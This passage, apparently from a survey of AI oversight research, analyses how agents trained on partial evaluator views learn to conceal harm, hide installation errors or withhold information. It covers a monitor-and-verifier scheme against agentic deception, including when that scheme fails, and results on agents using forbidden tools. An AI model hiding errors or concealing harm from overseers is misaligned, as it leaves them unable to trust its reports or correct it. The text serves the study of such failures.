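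The purchase had a utility of 0.81 by the shop's own measure, but a customer who knew only about the $950 machine would have no reason to rate it below 1. The difference is harm concealed from the customer. Oracle hindsight would reveal it, but outside a simulation people rarely learn about every option they turned down. The same lack of information protects an adviser that talks customers out of buying anything. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't have discovered that a suitable product was available.

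A world model can also omit a harm. Suppose it simulates a heater's warmth and running cost but never a fire. One heater looks worth 0.9 in the simulation but is really worth 0.4 because of the fire risk, and a safer one is worth 0.8 by either measure. Training would favour an adviser that recommends the first heater. As the theory predicts, that adviser has no reason to say anything false or distort the customer's beliefs, but the simulator's mistakes still determine what it recommends. The test with the weaker world model doesn't show how serious this problem is, because that model was less accurate in general rather than missing one kind of harm.

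Late harm is a matter of how long the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the aftermath, the difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. Take rewards between −1 and 1. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the largest possible error falls from 18 with no hindsight to 0.76 after 30 steps. If each step counts 0.99 times as much, it falls only from 198 to 146. The guarantee is strong when the user hardly cares about the distant future, which is also when late harm matters least.

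An adviser could therefore learn to favour choices whose harm arrives after the simulation ends, such as an investment that does well for five years and then collapses. The theorem also assumes the evaluator can work out an outcome's value from what they observe, so it doesn't cover harm that never becomes visible, however long the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, many-stage processes would need a more adaptive kind of simulation. Their experiments didn't test late harm, because customers learned about their purchase straight away.

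In the two software installation examples, how much a later test helps depends on the trace that harm leaves. An evaluator who runs a program that needs NumPy finds out at once whether the agent installed it. Skipping the installation then has a judged value of 1 instead of up to 5.5, and default logging, the best policy, has the highest judged value. But a program that needs CUDA fails whether the agent stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA and hid the error, so running it leaves the evaluator as uncertain as before. Only a test for the damage that a failed installation causes would distinguish the two cases.

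### A monitor that reads the whole run

The developer can also look at the run itself instead of waiting for its consequences. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, give that job to a second language model, the monitor. The agent still earns a reward based on the evaluator's partial view. The monitor reads the full trajectory and either accuses the agent of a particular deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, then scores the monitor's claim:

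- $+c$ for an accusation that the trajectory supports;
- 0 for a correct report that there was no deception;
- $-c$ for anything else, including false accusations and missed deception.

The monitor learns to maximise this score. The agent learns to maximise its reward minus $\lambda$ times the score, so a proven accusation lowers its objective by $\lambda c$.

How large must $\lambda$ be? Let $\Delta(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ be the amount by which the evaluator overrates policy $\pi$ on average, which is its concealed harm minus its overstated harm. Assume that the verifier is perfect and that some policy $\pi^*$ is both honest and truly optimal. Theorem 1 states that the agent ends up honest if, for every deceptive policy $\pi$,

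$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\text{score of the best claim about } \tau\big] > \Delta(\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

The condition requires the expected penalty to exceed what the agent gains from being misjudged. In the first CUDA example, hiding errors had an average overestimation of 1.5 and normal logging had none. Half the runs contained a hidden failure, so with $c = 1$ the expected penalty is $0.5\lambda$, and the condition requires $\lambda > 3$. Any $\lambda$ above 2 would be enough to make the agent prefer logging, because hiding errors looked better than logging them by only 1. The condition is stricter because it also counts the 0.5 of true value that hiding errors destroys.

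The monitor would remove deceptive inflation but not overjustification, because the agent would still pick whichever honest policy looks best to the evaluator, even if that policy is a bad one. In the second CUDA example, the agent runs a pointless installation but logs it fully, so there is no deception to accuse it of.

Real verifiers make mistakes, so let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the verifier's expected score on any possible claim. Theorem 2 requires $\varepsilon < c/2$, along with a stricter version of the penalty condition. The bound is half of $c$ because the verifier can misjudge both of the reports being compared. In an honest run, for example, the correct report should score 0 and a false accusation $-c$. If the verifier scores the correct report $\varepsilon$ too low and the false accusation $\varepsilon$ too high, the correct report still scores higher as long as $2\varepsilon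 < c$. If the error is larger than that, the monitor could gain by making a false accusation.

To reduce errors, the monitor has to name the behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. A simple text search checks that the quoted passages exist, and the verifier then reasons step by step about whether they support the accusation. Without the text search, the verifier approved 51 per cent of the claims it should have rejected, and without the reasoning it rejected 87 per cent of those it should have approved. With both, the best of three verifiers had error rates of 2 and 9 per cent respectively.

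Li and colleagues convert these rates into an estimate of $\varepsilon/c$, which is 0.18 for the best verifier, well under the limit of 0.5. But every estimate they report is twice the larger of the two error rates, which are averages over claims, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst case. A verifier that is right 91 per cent of the time but always wrong about one kind of claim would pass their check without meeting the theorem's condition.

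### How much the monitor helped

They tested the method in three settings. In the role-playing tasks, the agent has a hidden goal or a past mistake and must answer a user who asks about it. In SearchQA, the agent should research factual questions, but it can also access a forbidden source containing the answers. In WebShop, the agent shops among 1.18 million products and has two restricted tools that make the job easier. The agents had first learned to maximise task reward alone. The fixed monitor in the table uses the same verifier but doesn't learn.

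| Agent | Oversight | Deceptive role-play answers | SearchQA success within the rules | WebShop success within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 93.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Fixed monitor | 60.4% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Learning monitor | 6.3% | 38.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 76.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed monitor | 22.4% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Learning monitor | 9.4% | 46.8% | 79.7% |
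| Qwen3-8B | None | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed monitor | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Learning monitor | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

The paper's headline gains over the best alternative method, given as 26.0, 15.3 and 39.8 per cent, are percentage points averaged over the three agents. The gains varied widely between agents. In WebShop, they were 50 points for Gemma-3-4B and 64 for Qwen3-4B, but only about 5 for the largest agent. The role-playing results depend on verdicts from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with human annotators on 93 per cent of 480 samples.

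The results are good evidence that a monitor with the full record can stop an agent from using a forbidden tool, at least with small models. A call to such a tool appears in the record, so anyone who reads it can tell whether the agent used the tool. Other harms may not appear in the record, such as the loss of photographs in a folder that an agent deletes. A complete record is also of limited use if nobody can understand it, which is the problem that ELK addresses.

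If the system catches only some of the deception, the developer has to set a larger penalty. Li and colleagues point out that if task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any penalty $\lambda$ above 1 cancels the gain from deception. This assumes that every deception is penalised. With Gemma-3-4B as the verifier, the system caught 76 per cent of the deception, so $\lambda$ would have to be above about 1.3.

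### Paying to see more

A monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. A 3-billion-parameter model monitoring Qwen3-8B produced nearly the same results as a monitor the size of the agent. It is harder to reduce the human attention needed. A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick human judgments or a few thorough ones, and a mixture is often best.

Suppose the agent that clears a server runs 1,000 times. In 900 runs it works fast and logs everything, so its average harm is 2 and the evaluator judges it correctly. In the other 100 it suppresses the log, and the evaluator judges the average harm to be 0.5 when it is actually 2.5. The true average over all the runs is 2.05. Reading a log costs $1, comparing the server with its backup costs $50, and the developer has $2,000.

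Reading every log gives an estimate of 1.85, which is 0.2 too low, and paying several people to read each log wouldn't change it. Spending the whole budget on 40 randomly chosen backup comparisons gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 0.32. If the developer instead reads every log for $1,000 and spends the rest on backup comparisons for 20 of the runs whose logs are empty, the estimate is still unbiased and its standard error falls to about 0.05. Reading the logs gives accurate labels for most runs and shows which runs need the more expensive comparisons.

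The saving depends on knowing which records might be misleading. An empty log is easy to recognise, but a log that leaves out one deletion can look complete, so the developer would have to use some of the thorough checks on runs that look fine.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers who should decide when a human oversees an agent. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, but the operator on the floor can't see this. The retrieval is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot can go ahead or ask. If it asks, the operator can trust it or oversee, which here means stopping the retrieval if she expects it to do harm. Asking subtracts 100 from a reward that the human and the robot share, and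 overseeing subtracts $c_{\text{ov}}$.

The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bracket is broken. The retrieval then has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot, anticipating this, doesn't waste 100 on asking, and the stack falls. She would oversee only if her suspicion exceeded

$$q^* = \frac{430 + c_{\text{ov}}}{430 + 840}.$$

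Overseeing is free in Tong's example, which puts the threshold at 34 per cent. If overseeing cost 200, the threshold would rise to about 50 per cent, and more broken brackets would go unchecked.

The harm is avoidable because somebody knew about it. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, a question would tell her it was broken, whatever she had suspected before. The robot puts the chance that she minds falling stacks at one half. Asking would still improve the shared reward by an average of 96 per proposal, and it would be worthwhile as long as that chance was above 12 per cent.

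Without such an understanding, the operator learns from accidents. After a single retrieval with a broken bracket, her suspicion would rise above 34 per cent whatever she saw, because even the mildest outcome, a normal pick with some instability later, is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one. That retrieval costs 840 on average. The robot could instead ask every time the bracket is broken, expecting her to ignore the first question and act on the next. Tong shows that if the chance that she minds is above 12 per cent divided by the discount factor, this is better than never asking.

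Both sides in this game want the same thing, so the operator has no reason to suspect a bluff. But an agent trained on judged harm would ask whenever asking improved its score, so she couldn't safely infer danger from a question or safety from silence.

### When hiding something helps

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-meaning system won't always show people as much as it could. The discussion so far has assumed that it would. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that gives the human less information about the world than another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward would. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant that shares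 the human's goals might do this.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a human observes is to pass on something only the assistant knows. For example, a robot that can't speak might find that one of two pumps is faulty and cover that pump's gauge. The operator loses a reading, but if she knows what a covered gauge means, she learns that the pump is faulty, which is more important. An assistant can have this reason to interfere even when the human acts optimally. But Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, though single actions may.

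The assistant may also want to learn what the human likes. Suppose it will book ten hotel stays for someone who prefers either quiet or central hotels. For the first stay, the quiet hotel has a large discount. If she sees the discount, she will take that hotel whatever her taste, and the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant hides it, her choice shows which kind of hotel she prefers, and the assistant can use that to book the other nine stays. The assistant has this incentive to hide the discount only if she thinks just about the immediate choice. The incentive goes away if she plays optimally, taking into account what her choice will teach the assistant, or if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

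The remaining reason is that people make mistakes, and more information can lead to more of them. Suppose one of two routes is always safer, by 2 units of harm on dry days and 8 on wet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with $\beta = 1$ who knows the weather takes the more harmful route 12 per cent of the time on dry days and almost never on wet days, or 6 per cent of the time overall. If the assistant hides the weather, the traveller knows only that the difference averages 5 units, and takes the more harmful route 0.7 per cent of the time. The average harm from mistakes falls from 0.12 to 0.03. Hiding the weather would not help a traveller who always took the safer route.

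Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because it needn't create false beliefs. A human who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain but stays well calibrated. If the policy keeps changing, she needs to know the starting policy and the rule by which it changes to stay calibrated. Evaluators who judge a system during training rarely know either, so they would have trouble telling helpful omissions from harmful ones.

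Penalizing every action that reduces what people see would therefore discourage some useful help. But the traveller has to choose a route, while an evaluator who sets a harm cost only has to judge what happened. A developer could let the assistant simplify what the traveller sees and still give the evaluator the full record.
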